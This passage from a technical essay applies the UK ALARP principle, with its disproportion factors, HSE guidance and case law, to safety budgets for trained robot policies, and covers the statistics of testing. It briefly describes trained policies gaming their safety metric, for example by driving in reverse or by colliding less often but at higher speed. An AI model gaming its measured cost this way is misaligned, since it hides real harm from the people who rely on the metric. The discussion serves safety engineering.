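where *J<sub>r</sub>* and *J<sub>c</sub>* are the policy's expected reward and safety cost per episode. Under conditions that come below, there is a value of λ, zero or more, at which the maximum of this expression is exactly *V*(*d*). No policy can then do better than the maximum, so for every policy π

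$$J_r(\pi) \le V(d) + \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Now change the budget to *d*′. Every policy that meets the new budget has a safety cost of at most *d*′, and therefore

$$V(d') \le V(d) + \lambda\,(d' - d)$$

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ that meets the curve *V* at *d*, and the curve never rises above it. If the curve is smooth at *d*, its slope there is also λ. This slope is the shadow price, the task reward lost by tightening the budget by one unit.

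Two conversions into money complete the rule. Let *m* be what the company loses for each unit of reward, and *h* the harm that each unit of safety cost does on average. Tightening the budget slightly, by δ, costs *m*λδ per episode and removes *h*δ of harm. The company therefore stops where

$$m\,\lambda = g\,h$$

In the grocery example, the robots earn one point of reward for each delivery on time, so *m* is £5. Each second of budget corresponds to 1.6 collisions a year across the fleet, or £32,000 of harm. At *g* = 3, the company stops when cutting another second would make more than 3 × £32,000 ÷ £5 = 19,200 deliveries late each year. Each second cut between 10 and 5 makes 12,800 deliveries late, so the company cuts the budget to 5 seconds. It stops there because each second cut between 5 and 2 would make about 74,700 late.

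The derivation assumes that some policy meets the budget with room to spare and that the company can mix policies, for instance by choosing at random before each delivery which of two to run. If half the deliveries use the policy for a 10-second budget and half use the policy for a 5-second budget, the fleet meets a budget of 7.5 seconds and earns the average of the two rewards. With mixing, the curve therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points, and the shadow price never falls as the budget tightens. A company that deploys one policy everywhere doesn't have this guarantee.

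The policy must also use its whole budget. If the robots spend 7 seconds near people under a budget of 10, cutting the budget to 9 loses no reward and prevents no collisions. Harm must be proportional to safety cost too, or *h* changes along the curve. For example, the seconds that a tighter budget eliminates could be mostly slow, harmless passes in a queue.

The reward has to measure usefulness, not safety. For the sepsis policy that Jia and colleagues modified, a loss of reward meant more expected deaths, so the loss belongs in *R*, where it reduces the benefit of the measure. If the hospital counted the loss in *S*, it would multiply the deaths from sudden dose changes by *g* but not the deaths from worse treatment.

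Finally, the shadow price leaves out the fixed sacrifice of retraining and testing. Cutting the budget from 10 seconds to 9.9 would remove £3,200 of harm a year, but a £2,600 round of tests would offset most of that benefit. HSE recognises that a measure in a factory may be reasonably practicable during a shutdown for planned maintenance even if it wouldn't justify a shutdown of its own. A company that retrains its policy every quarter can likewise tighten the budget at the next retraining, when it will have to pay for the tests anyway.

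### Why one training run gives a poor estimate

The final value of λ from a training run is an unreliable estimate of the slope. Training programs usually raise λ when the policy exceeds the budget and lower it when the policy is under, so λ tends to swing up and down, and its final value depends partly on when the run stopped. That value equals the shadow price only if the run has found the best policy, which nobody can check for a large network. Even an exact value gives the slope at only one budget, so the company could use it to decide whether to keep tightening the budget, but not how far.

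Comparing one run at each of two budgets has a different problem, which is that random seeds add noise to the result. Suppose seeds make the yearly sacrifice vary with a standard deviation of £100,000, or two percentage points of on-time deliveries. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about £141,000. The true sacrifice in cutting the budget from 10 seconds to 5 is £320,000, but the company could easily measure £180,000 or £460,000, which would give ratios of 1.1 or 2.9.

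The error matters much more for smaller steps. The true cost of going from 10 to 9 might be £45,000, but the error would still be £141,000, so the tighter budget would often appear to make more deliveries on time. With 25 seeds at each budget, the error falls to £28,000, which is small enough for the step from 10 to 5 but not from 10 to 9. It is usually better to test a few widely spaced budgets, fit a smooth curve through all the results, and read the slope from that.

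The same ratio can also help the company choose which setting to change first. If the next cut in the budget has a ratio of 2 and a slightly stricter filter has a ratio of 0.5, the company should start with the filter and then measure the ratio for the budget cut again. Rushton and Finch (2018), in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration*, note that ranking measures by risk removed per unit of sacrifice can give a different order from ranking them by total risk removed. For a continuous setting, the total risk removed depends on the size of the step the company happened to test, so the ratio is a better guide to what to try next. The company must still take the other measures that pass the test.

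### The size of the step changes the answer

Suppose the company treats the cut from 25 seconds to 2 as a single measure. It would prevent 36.8 collisions, worth £736,000, at a sacrifice of £1.6 million, a ratio of 2.2. The whole cut passes at *g* = 3, although its last step has a ratio of 11.7 and would fail badly on its own, and it fails at *g* = 1, although its first two steps would pass easily. A company that wanted to do nothing could therefore bundle the cheap steps with the expensive one and reject them all, and a campaigner who wanted the tightest budget could use the same bundle to demand it.

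Splitting a step can also require more of the company. Suppose it tests budgets of 4 and 3 seconds as well, and finds yearly sacrifices of £640,000 and £920,000. The ratios for the steps from 5 to 4, 4 to 3 and 3 to 2 are then 5.0, 8.8 and 21.3. At *g* = 10 the company could refuse the single step from 5 to 2, but it must take the first two smaller steps and may then stop at 3.

HSE addresses one side of this problem by asking duty-holders to consider measures location by location, because a measure that is too expensive across a whole system may still be reasonably practicable where the risk is high or the sacrifice is low. ONR also expects them to consider partial options. A company therefore can't reject 15 seconds by showing that 2 seconds is too expensive.

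The guidance is much less clear about a bundle that passes. HSE says that the starting point should be the present situation and that each option should be compared with it. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a policy note for inspectors of major-hazard sites, asks for the same baseline when options are combined. For the grocery robots, this gives quite different ratios:

| New budget | Compared with the previous row | Compared with the present 25 seconds |
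|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 10 seconds | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 5 seconds | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 2 seconds | 11.7 | 2.2 |

HSE also expects the duty-holder to adopt the option with the lowest remaining risk, provided its costs aren't grossly disproportionate. Read literally, the comparison with the present would require 5 seconds at *g* = 1 and 2 seconds at *g* = 3, each one row tighter than under the step-by-step rule.

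The step-by-step rule makes more sense for a continuous setting. Under the literal reading, a company that went straight from 25 seconds would have to go to 2, while one that moved to 5 in January and reconsidered in February could refuse to go further. For a new installation, HSE starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable. If that were 10 seconds, the ratio for 2 seconds would be 5.6, and at *g* = 3 a new fleet could refuse the 2-second budget that an older, more dangerous fleet had to accept. HSE's proviso about grossly disproportionate costs also supports assessing the last £1.12 million separately, because that spending prevents fewer than five collisions. Still, an inspector could reasonably read the guidance the other way, so a company that relies on the step-by-step rule should record both ratios and explain its choice.

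### Putting money on harm

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* puts the test in the same form: a measure may not be worth doing if costs divided by benefits exceed the disproportion factor. The checklist was updated in July 2024, but its values for preventing harm date from 2003:

| Harm prevented | HSE value (2003) |
|---|---|
| Death | £1,336,800, doubled for cancer |
| Permanently incapacitating injury | £207,200 |
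| Serious injury, with recovery in months | £20,500 |
| Slight injury, such as cuts and bruises | £300 |

The values include medical costs, lost output and an amount for the human cost. They are averages for preventing a small risk to many people, not a price for any particular person's life. HSE's guidance on chemical sites, since withdrawn, used about £1.65 million per death in 2008, which is already 23% higher. HSE bases its figures on the Department for Transport's values for road casualties, so a company making a decision now should look up the department's latest ones. Using old, lower values makes it too easy to reject a risk reduction. If the harm from a collision with a grocery robot were £40,000 instead of £20,000, every ratio would halve. The last step would then have a ratio of 5.8, and at *g* = 10 the company would have to take it.

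HSE's example is a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating this risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283. HSE considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely, so it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £93,000. The company would have to justify using a smaller factor. The amount is small for such a terrible accident because the chance of an explosion over 25 years is only 1 in 4,000.

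The company may count only its own losses as sacrifice. A customer's annoyance at late groceries doesn't count unless it costs the company something. The company also can't count deferred production as lost production. If a robot makes a delivery an hour late and the customer still pays, the company can count the refund or the extra hour of running the robot, but not the whole value of the order.

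HSE allows discounting, which gives less weight to money in later years. It uses a lower rate for safety benefits (at most 1.5% a year) than for costs (at least 3.5%). Over ten years, a benefit keeps at least 86% of its value and a cost keeps at most 71%. This can help a measure with large future costs pass the test, but it hardly matters for a policy that the company will replace within a year.

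HSE usually expects a sensitivity analysis, in which the company changes its assumptions and checks whether the conclusion survives. Because inputs can be wrong by a factor of three or more, HSE doesn't find it compelling if a measure exceeds the disproportion factor by less than a factor of three, unless the company has already used cautious values. The step from 5 seconds to 2 exceeds a disproportion factor of 3 by 3.9 times, which is fairly convincing, but it exceeds a factor of 10 by only 1.2 times. At *g* = 10, the company would therefore need better evidence before refusing the step.

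Rushton and Finch consider it undesirable for a small change in interest rates to reverse an ALARP decision. The step from 10 seconds to 5 has a ratio of exactly 2.0, so at *g* = 2 a rise of one penny in the cost of a late delivery would change the result. Near the boundary, the company should rely on the engineering reasons and, if still in doubt, choose the safer setting.

### How large the factor should be

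HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis mention rules of thumb for *g* from the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. He suggested about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones.

The note for major-hazard inspectors uses a similar range. The factor is at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with unacceptable risk. Between these, it is a matter of professional judgement. Under the note, inspectors should treat a ratio of 2 or less as a reason to require the measure even when the risk is close to broadly acceptable, because 2 may not differ significantly from 1 given the uncertainty. Under this guidance, the company should take the step from 10 seconds to 5.

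Since *g* depends on the risk, it may fall as the company tightens the budget. A fleet might start with a factor of 10 and reach a level of risk where only 3 is appropriate. The company should therefore base the factor for each step on the risk remaining before that step. It should also check the risk to the people most exposed, such as cyclists who meet the robots every morning, because a few people could face a much higher risk even if the average is low.

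The number of people who could die at once also matters. HSE thinks society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, and wants the judgement of what counts as gross disproportion to reflect this. The withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, however, cited research that questioned putting this aversion into a formula, and favoured using the expected number of deaths.

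### Whether "gross" belongs in the test

Some lawyers think the factor should be 1 or less. Their best-known support comes from Lord Mance, who found for the employers in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about deafness from factory noise. He called the gross disproportion test an unjustified gloss on the statute. In his view, the employer only has to show that it did all that was reasonably practicable. The two dissenting judges, however, referred to the test.

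Elliott, a consultant and qualified barrister, and Appleby, a solicitor, argue against requiring the disproportion to be "gross". They note that *Edwards* was a civil claim, decided 25 years before the Health and Safety at Work Act, and that the court had too little evidence about the risk and the sacrifice to apply the test it described. In *Marshall v Gotham*, a few years later, none of the judges in the House of Lords used the term "gross disproportion". Three preferred an earlier case in which the question was whether the precautions were "disproportionate", without "grossly".

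Elliott and Appleby also argue that a lapse should have to be worse to count as a crime than to require compensation. They suggest setting the civil threshold at the Department for Transport's value for preventing a death, then £1.5 million, and the criminal threshold at about a third of that. In effect, *g* would be 1 in a civil claim and one third in a prosecution. The grocery company would then owe compensation if it stopped short of 10 seconds, but would commit a crime only if it stopped short of 15.

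The argument from criminal law is weaker than it looks. Under section 40 of the Act, which Rushton and Finch quote, the accused has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Elliott and Appleby acknowledge this burden, but they derive their lower threshold from the prosecution's duty to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, even though the company bears the burden of proof on whether a further measure was worthwhile.

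HSE has two further reasons for a bias towards safety. One is Lord Justice Tucker's remark in *Edwards* that cost should weigh less as the risk grows. The other is that estimates are imprecise, and an error that leaves people in danger has worse consequences than one that wastes some money. Also, the people a robot hits are rarely the ones who save money by running it faster, so with *g* = 1 a company could do almost £1 of harm to a stranger for each £1 it saved.

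The strongest argument against a large factor is that, at *g* = 10 and HSE's 2003 value, a company could have to spend £13.4 million to prevent one death when the same money might prevent several elsewhere. But a company that is free to refuse the measure is unlikely to spend the savings on other people's safety, so this is a better argument for changing public policy than for exempting one company.

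Regulators still apply the gross disproportion test. ONR's October 2025 guide bases it on *Edwards* and "subsequent rulings". The nuclear taskforce wanted to replace it with a test of proportionality, in wording substantively identical to a proposal from Burges Salmon. In its response, *Building our nuclear nation*, the government instead promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, without reducing the protection of workers and the public. Until a court or Parliament settles the matter, a robot company should expect inspectors to use a factor above 1.

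The dispute affects few of the decisions about the grocery robots' budget. Anyone who accepts a factor of 1 would require the first two cuts, and hardly anyone would require the last. Choosing a factor of 3 instead of 1 changes only the decision on the step from 10 seconds to 5, which would prevent eight collisions a year for £320,000.

### When tightening is almost free

Some steps involve hardly any sacrifice. Suppose another hour of training costs £2 in electricity, and the company is about to test the policy anyway. At *g* = 3 and £20,000 per collision, the company must run the extra hour if it expects to prevent more than one collision in 30,000 years. The same is true of the next hour. As long as *S*′ is close to zero and training still helps a little, the rule gives no stopping point.

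The sacrifice to weigh against a reduction in risk is often lost usefulness. Changing a filter threshold costs nothing, but a strict enough threshold will make the delivery robots stop for harmless things such as pigeons. The UK Ministry of Defence (2019) includes "the loss of defence capability" in the cost of reducing a risk. For the robots, the equivalent loss is late and abandoned deliveries.

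Tightening may also move risk elsewhere. Where the new risk comes from a different hazard, HSE requires the duty-holder to reduce both risks ALARP, rather than simply subtract the new risk from the benefit. If the new risk is still the greater one after that, the duty-holder should not introduce the measure. HSE's example is scaffold fans, the sloping screens that catch falling objects, which protect the public but could lead to falls among the workers who put them up. Suppose a stricter filter strands more grocery robots in cycle lanes, and staff have to walk into traffic to free them. If the added risk to staff, even with proper precautions, is greater than the risk the filter removes for everyone else, the company should leave the filter as it is.

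Often, though, the company reaches the limits of measurement first. No practical test can detect one collision in 30,000 years, so the company can't know whether another hour of training reduces the risk or increases it. Stopping at about this point has some legal support. Elliott and Appleby quote Lord Hope's statement in *R v Chargot* that the Act is directed at "a material risk" which any reasonable person would appreciate and guard against.

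A rule that risks below some level need no further reduction would also provide a stopping point. HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites came close to this. Once a risk was broadly acceptable and the site followed good practice, HSE assumed that further measures were not reasonably practicable, though it still expected operators to consider "obvious and cheap" ones. In its response on nuclear regulation, the government asked an expert panel to consider whether ONR should treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there are compelling reasons not to. Such a rule would save a lot of work where each improvement requires construction, but it suits trained policies less well, because a company could leave a safer threshold unused even when adopting it would take one line of configuration.

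### When the harm could be catastrophic

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI systems in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Engineers usually calculate risk by combining a harm's probability with its severity. Feakins et al. write that if a system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of that harm "would appear to be infinite". Any probability above zero would then give an infinite risk, and no developer could ever justify deployment. Feakins et al. think ALARP eases this problem, because the person responsible for the risk might deploy the system anyway once further reductions would be grossly disproportionate.

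The marginal rule doesn't support this. If severity is infinite, any measure that reduces the probability has an infinite benefit, so the ratio of a finite sacrifice to that benefit is zero, which is below every possible *g*. The developer would have to take every such measure, including not deploying the system. The developer also couldn't rank the measures, since a large reduction and a tiny one would have the same infinite value. Gross disproportion can only arise if somebody first gives the catastrophe a finite value, which already removes the problem of infinite severity.

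A finite value gives an answer, but not a reliable one. At HSE's 2003 figure, eight billion deaths come to about £10.7 quadrillion. A measure that reduced the probability by one in a billion would be worth £10.7 million, and at *g* = 10 a developer would have to spend up to £107 million on it. But nobody can estimate such a small change in probability with any confidence. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 either way, the required spending could be anywhere from £107,000 to £107 billion.

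Feakins and colleagues can be read more generously as treating ALARP as a structured judgement rather than a calculation, since they say the problem shows the need for rigorous, context-specific assessment. Miller (2019), in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, argues on more general grounds, including the limits of predictive methods, that only a well-reasoned argument can make a legally sound case. HSE takes a similar approach to major hazards. Where serious harm is plausible and the science is too uncertain to rule out a measure by cost-benefit analysis, it applies the precautionary principle and expects duty-holders to adopt measures that look reasonable on their face. This is good advice for choosing safeguards, but it doesn't settle how much remaining risk would be too much.

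ALARP can't settle that by itself, because it compares a risk only with the next available reduction. Suppose a company uses a trained policy to control part of a chemical plant, and each of the 50 nearest residents has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of dying in a gas release. The expected 0.025 deaths a year are valued at £33,420. Even at *g* = 10, the company could refuse a measure that would remove the whole risk for £1 million a year. If there were no cheaper measure, the risk would be ALARP, even though it would be five times HSE's suggested limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public.

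The upper limit protects these residents. HSE doesn't let a company use cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, so the plant would have to change or stop. Without a limit, people applying ALARP tend to look for ways to reduce an activity's risks without asking whether the activity should happen at all. HSE accepts in its principles that, in rare cases, a business can't achieve its essential purpose without a particular design. HSE then couldn't reject the design if that would stop the business, and would instead ask how to make the design's risks ALARP. A developer whose essential purpose was to build the most powerful AI system possible could make the same argument.

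In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give further reasons for upper limits. A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It can also bring the company's decisions closer to what society would accept, especially if a regulator sets it. They recognise that estimates of risk from advanced AI are still very unreliable, and that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend using limits on risk mainly to help set limits on capabilities, which developers can test more reliably. For example, a developer might estimate how much a system's ability to help design a biological weapon would raise the risk of an attack, and decide in advance what level of ability requires stronger safeguards.

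## Showing that a reduction is real and deciding when to stop testing

Under the rule for tightening a setting, the company compares the sacrifice of each further step with the harm it removes. It can usually work out the sacrifice from invoices and delivery records. It has to use tests to estimate the harm removed, and random variation in the results can easily hide the effect of a small step.

For the delivery robots, the engineer expects one more night of training to cut collisions from 0.8 to 0.7 per 10,000 deliveries. A standard formula gives the number of trials each policy needs before a test can reliably tell two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, apart:

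$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist (its significance level). For the robots, *n* is about 11.8 million deliveries per policy, or nearly 12 years of work for the whole fleet. Because the difference is squared, detecting a reduction half as large takes about four times as many trials.

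### The price of proof

Simulation is much faster but still costs money. If each simulated delivery costs a tenth of a penny, confirming a benefit of £2,000 a year by testing both policies would cost about £23,500. Sacrifice under *Edwards* covers time and trouble as well as money, so it can include testing. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, similarly treat millions of miles of road testing as impracticable because of the time and money required.

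Adding £23,500 to the £3,000 for the extra night brings the ratio of sacrifice to benefit to about 13, which would exceed even a disproportion factor of 10. A company could refuse almost any small improvement by insisting on proving it first. But the duty is to reduce risk, and nothing in *Edwards* requires statistical proof of each reduction. The sacrifice should include the £2,600 of tests that check whether the new policy has become dangerous in some way, because those tests are necessary. It should also include tests that only measure the size of an improvement if the company has a good reason not to adopt the improvement without them.

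The company can also measure the reduction with fewer deliveries if the simulator can replay the same streets and pedestrians for both policies. Most deliveries will then end the same way under each policy, and only those that end differently affect the estimated reduction. Suppose the new policy avoids 0.15 of the old policy's collisions per 10,000 deliveries and adds 0.05 new ones. The company then needs about 1.6 million pairs of deliveries instead of 11.8 million deliveries per policy.

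Another option is to check the results as they come in, using a sequential test that adjusts for the repeated checks. Without that adjustment, a company that stops as soon as the new policy is ahead will often mistake a lucky start for a real improvement. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), one sequential test reduced the number of robot trials by up to 32%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to graded scores, which contain more information than a pass or fail. For the robots, the score could be the closest distance to a pedestrian on each trip.

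### What 1,000 trials established about one vehicle

Imrie and colleagues required their simulated delivery vehicle to reach its destination in at least 60% of missions, and it did so in 602 of 1,000 internal trials (60.2%). The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, is about 57% to 63%. A vehicle with a true rate of 59% would still score 60% or more in about a quarter of such tests. The vehicle needed 626 successes to show with 95% confidence that it met the requirement. If its true rate is 60.2%, a test would need about 370,000 trials to have a good chance of showing that it meets the requirement.

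The independent team's 500 random trials gave a success rate of 60.8%, and pooling them with the internal trials still leaves a range of about 58% to 63%. It is just as uncertain whether the vehicle fails this requirement near the obstacle, where it succeeded in 57.6% of 250 trials. A vehicle with a true success rate of exactly 60% would do that badly about one time in four.

The results are much better for the collision requirement. The vehicle hit the obstacle in 27 of the 500 random trials, or 5.4%, with an interval of roughly 4% to 8%. The whole interval is comfortably below the 10% limit.

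The collision results also show how easily a company could mistake chance for improvement. The same policy had a collision rate of 7.56% in the internal trials and 5.4% in the independent random trials, a fall of nearly 30%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. If the developers had trained the vehicle for another 500 episodes between the two tests, they would probably have attributed the fall to the training.

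Detecting a real fall from 5.4% to 4.4% takes about 7,300 trials per policy, and a fall to 4.9% takes about 30,700. Robotics researchers usually run far fewer. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, uses ten trials per task, which leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. Averaging over all tasks gives a much more precise result, but it is little help in estimating how often a particular task hurts people.

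The requirement on unsafe zones limits each mission to 20 steps, but the team reported an average across missions. With an average of 15.94 steps, as many as three-quarters of the missions could have gone over the limit. Running more trials would not fix this, because the team needed to count the missions that went over.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose the count had been zero in 1,000 missions. The true rate could still be above zero, and a simple calculation gives an upper limit. If each mission has a chance *p* of breaking the requirement, the chance that none of *n* missions does so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

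$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 1,000 missions ran without breaking the limit, the team could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 0.3% of missions break it.

To show in this way that the delivery robots collide less than once per 10,000 deliveries, the company needs 30,000 deliveries without a collision. At their estimated rate of 0.8 collisions per 10,000 deliveries, the robots have only a 9% chance of achieving this. If they collide once, the company needs about 47,000 deliveries instead. It has to plan for this before testing starts, because it cannot discard an unlucky run and begin again.

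The rule is impractical for deaths because the robots cause an expected 0.004 deaths a year, and confirming that rate would take 750 years without a death. The company instead has to count collisions and estimate what share of them are fatal. The assumed share of one in 20,000 is therefore as important as the collision rate and needs its own evidence, such as injury records by speed and robot weight.

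The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the robots' real work. A thousand deliveries along the same ten streets provide much less evidence than a thousand along different streets. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, similarly states that when a policy is tested on objects it has never handled, the number of objects matters rather than the number of attempts. A company planning to enter a new city should therefore count streets as well as deliveries.

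### Simulated trials need real ones

More simulation reduces random error but does not correct errors in the simulator itself. With 11.8 million simulated deliveries, the company could measure very precisely how the robots behave among pedestrians who never change direction, but not among those who do. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues list advantages of simulation, including repeatable tests and accidents that hurt nobody, but also mention simulators in which trees moved and pedestrians were unrealistically fast.

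*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to correct such errors. The tester runs a few trials both in reality and in a simulated copy of the same scene, then adds the average difference to the result of a much larger simulation. Suppose robots pass too close to 2.0% of pedestrians in the large simulation. In the paired trials, the rate is 3.5% on the street and 2.5% in simulation. Adding the difference of 1.0 percentage point gives a corrected estimate of 3.0%, with a margin of error that reflects both sets of trials.

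Badithela and colleagues tried this on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method saved over a quarter of the real trials. In another experiment, the simulated results barely correlated with the real ones, and the method saved none. Even where the simulator was useful, the benefit levelled off, because the interval can't become narrower than the uncertainty in the real-world correction.

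An ALARP decision depends on the difference between two policies. Simulation helps here because errors that affect both policies equally cancel out, but an error that favours the new policy would exaggerate the improvement. Further training in the simulator also gives a policy more practice at exploiting the simulator's flaws, so some of the improvement may disappear on the street. The company should therefore run paired real trials with both policies, not only the old one.

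### Pricing the next test

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for deciding how much testing is enough. Three of the five authors are affiliated with HSE, though the paper isn't HSE guidance. Its example is a neural network that labels radiographs (X-ray images) of welds as sound or as having one of three defects: cracking, porosity (gas bubbles) or lack of penetration, where the weld metal doesn't reach all the way through the joint. An unrepaired defect can cause a pressure vessel to leak or burst.

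They compare three ways of inspecting welds. In the manual strategy, an inspector examines every radiograph for £350 and never makes a mistake. In the automated strategy, the company repairs whatever the network reports, and pays for two repairs if it names the wrong defect. In the hybrid strategy, the inspector checks only the radiographs that the network labels as cracking or lack of penetration. The calculation then runs as follows:

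1. List what each outcome costs. Repairs cost £500 for porosity, £1,000 for cracking and £3,000 for lack of penetration. A failure costs about £97,500 on average: three in four are minor, at around £50,000, and the rest average £240,000. Unrepaired lack of penetration incurs the full amount, cracking half and porosity a tenth.
2. Test the network. On 246 radiographs, it called 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous ones sound. It labelled all 60 cases of lack of penetration correctly.
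3. Turn the counts into error rates that allow for the small sample. The method in effect adds one imaginary radiograph to each possible result. The chance of calling lack of penetration sound is then 1 in 64, or 1.6%, even though the network never did so.
4. Multiply each error rate by its cost to find the expected cost of every strategy, and choose the cheapest.
5. Repeat the choice for many possible sets of true error rates, picking the cheapest strategy each time as if the rates were known. The average saving compared with step 4 is the value of perfect information, the most that any further test could be worth.

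Step 4 gives these costs per radiograph:

| True state of the weld | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid strategy is cheapest for sound welds, while the inspector is cheapest for welds with any of the three kinds of defect. Nobody knows in advance which welds are defective, so the best strategy for a whole project depends on how common each kind of defect is. If the three are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

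The paper's main figure is the value of further verification, calculated in step 5. This is up to £5,107 for 100 radiographs showing lack of penetration, but nothing for sound welds, because the hybrid would remain cheapest whatever the tests found. The paper's most useful idea is that a test has value only if its result could change a decision, so the company should not automatically spend its testing budget where it is most uncertain.

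### Break-even is too early to stop

Di Francesco and colleagues conclude that model risk is ALARP once further verification would cost more than it is worth, which is a break-even point with a disproportion factor of 1. But HSE states in its note for major-hazard inspectors that the disproportion "must always be gross". Everett (2026), in *An Expected Value Approach to "As Safe as Reasonably Practicable"*, observes a similar conflict at NASA, where standard decision analysis picks the option with the highest expected value and makes no allowance for the agency's principle that safety should be given up only to avoid a disproportionate loss elsewhere.

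The difference matters most when choosing a strategy. Suppose 95% of welds are sound and the defects are equally common. Using the inspector for every weld instead of the hybrid would add about £295 per weld in inspection and repairs, and prevent about £88 of expected failure costs. If those failure costs are all harm to people, the ratio of added cost to prevented harm is 3.4, so the company may use the hybrid at *g* = 3 but has to keep the inspector at *g* = 10. At *g* = 1, the hybrid is acceptable if more than 84.5% of welds are sound. That threshold rises to about 94% at *g* = 3 and 98% at *g* = 10.

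For lack-of-penetration defects, however, the best strategy before further testing is to use the faultless inspector. A test could only show that the network is good enough to replace the inspector and save the £350 fee. The £5,107 is therefore a saving on inspection, after allowing for a few more failures. The safety duty doesn't require anyone to pursue that saving, so multiplying £5,107 by 3 doesn't give the required spending on verification.

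The figure also overstates what testing is worth. No real test gives perfect information, and the calculation assumes that the company learns what each failure would cost, which no test of the network could reveal. On the published inputs, learning only the error rates would be worth a little over £3,200. The calculation also values information separately for each type of weld, as if the company could choose a strategy after learning which defect was present.

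Assuming a faultless inspector makes the comparison harder for the network, as Di Francesco and colleagues intend, and they say the method works equally well with realistic error rates. The assumption has a large effect, because an inspector who missed just over 1.2% of cases of lack of penetration would be as expensive as the automated strategy. Against a perfect inspector, the network has to miss fewer than about 1 in 280 such cases to compete. By the rule of three, showing this would take around 840 such radiographs without a miss, and the test set had 60.

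The method works for ALARP if the company weights harm by *g* from the start. Suppose a stricter safety filter would involve a sacrifice of £3,000 a year, and the company thinks it equally likely to prevent 20 collisions or none. At £200 per collision and *g* = 3, the expected benefit counts as £6,000, so the company should fit the filter. A perfect test would be worth £1,500, because it would let the company avoid the £3,000 in the half of cases where the filter is useless. If the test costs more than that, the company should fit the filter without testing it.

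### Three ways to mistake luck for safety

Imrie and colleagues report results for one trained policy. Even a perfect measurement of that policy would not show how well 500 episodes of training usually work, because results can vary with the random seed. This is acceptable for a company that will deploy exactly that policy, but a company that retrains every quarter needs to test policies trained with different seeds, not just run more trials on one.

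Choosing the best of many runs can make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose a company trains ten policies that all have a true collision rate of 5.4% and tests each one 500 times. The best will typically score just under 4% by luck. If the company reports that score, it will appear to have cut collisions by more than a quarter without having made anything safer. Choosing the best run is still sensible, since in practice some policies really are better, but the company has to test the selected policy again in fresh trials. AMLAS-RL provides for this by having a separate team verify the selected policy.

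A policy can lower its measured safety cost without lowering harm. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which might satisfy the reward but still endanger its load. Suppose a new policy for the delivery robots cuts collisions from 80 to 64 a year but raises the average impact speed from 2 km/h to 3 km/h. Each impact then carries 2.25 times the energy, and the total energy of all impacts rises by 80%, which a count of collisions would miss. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues recommend linking performance measures to the hazard analysis. The company should also keep at least one measure of harm out of training, so that the policy cannot learn to satisfy it.

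### Confidence as something to raise

A 1998 study of computers in the British nuclear industry recommended supplementing ALARP with ACARP, the principle that people should be as confident as reasonably practicable that a safety claim is true. This would make testing a duty in its own right. Nobody had adopted the recommendation by 2007, but Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argue in *Confidence* that it follows from ALARP anyway.

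A failure rate can't be below zero but could be many times higher than expected, so uncertainty raises the average of the possible rates. In the paper's example, the most likely failure rate is 3 in 1,000. The average is 4 in 1,000 with modest uncertainty and 10 in 1,000 with wide uncertainty. Successful tests rule out the worst possibilities, which lowers the average even though the system hasn't changed.

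Suppose the robot company is 95% sure that its rate is 0.8 collisions per 10,000 deliveries but thinks there is a 5% chance that the simulator is wrong and the true rate is 8. The expected rate is then 1.16, which is above the limit of 1.0. A supervised street trial that would reveal the problem has a 5% chance of preventing 720 collisions a year. That is an average of 36 collisions a year, worth £7,200. If the trial costs £5,000, the company should run it even at *g* = 1.

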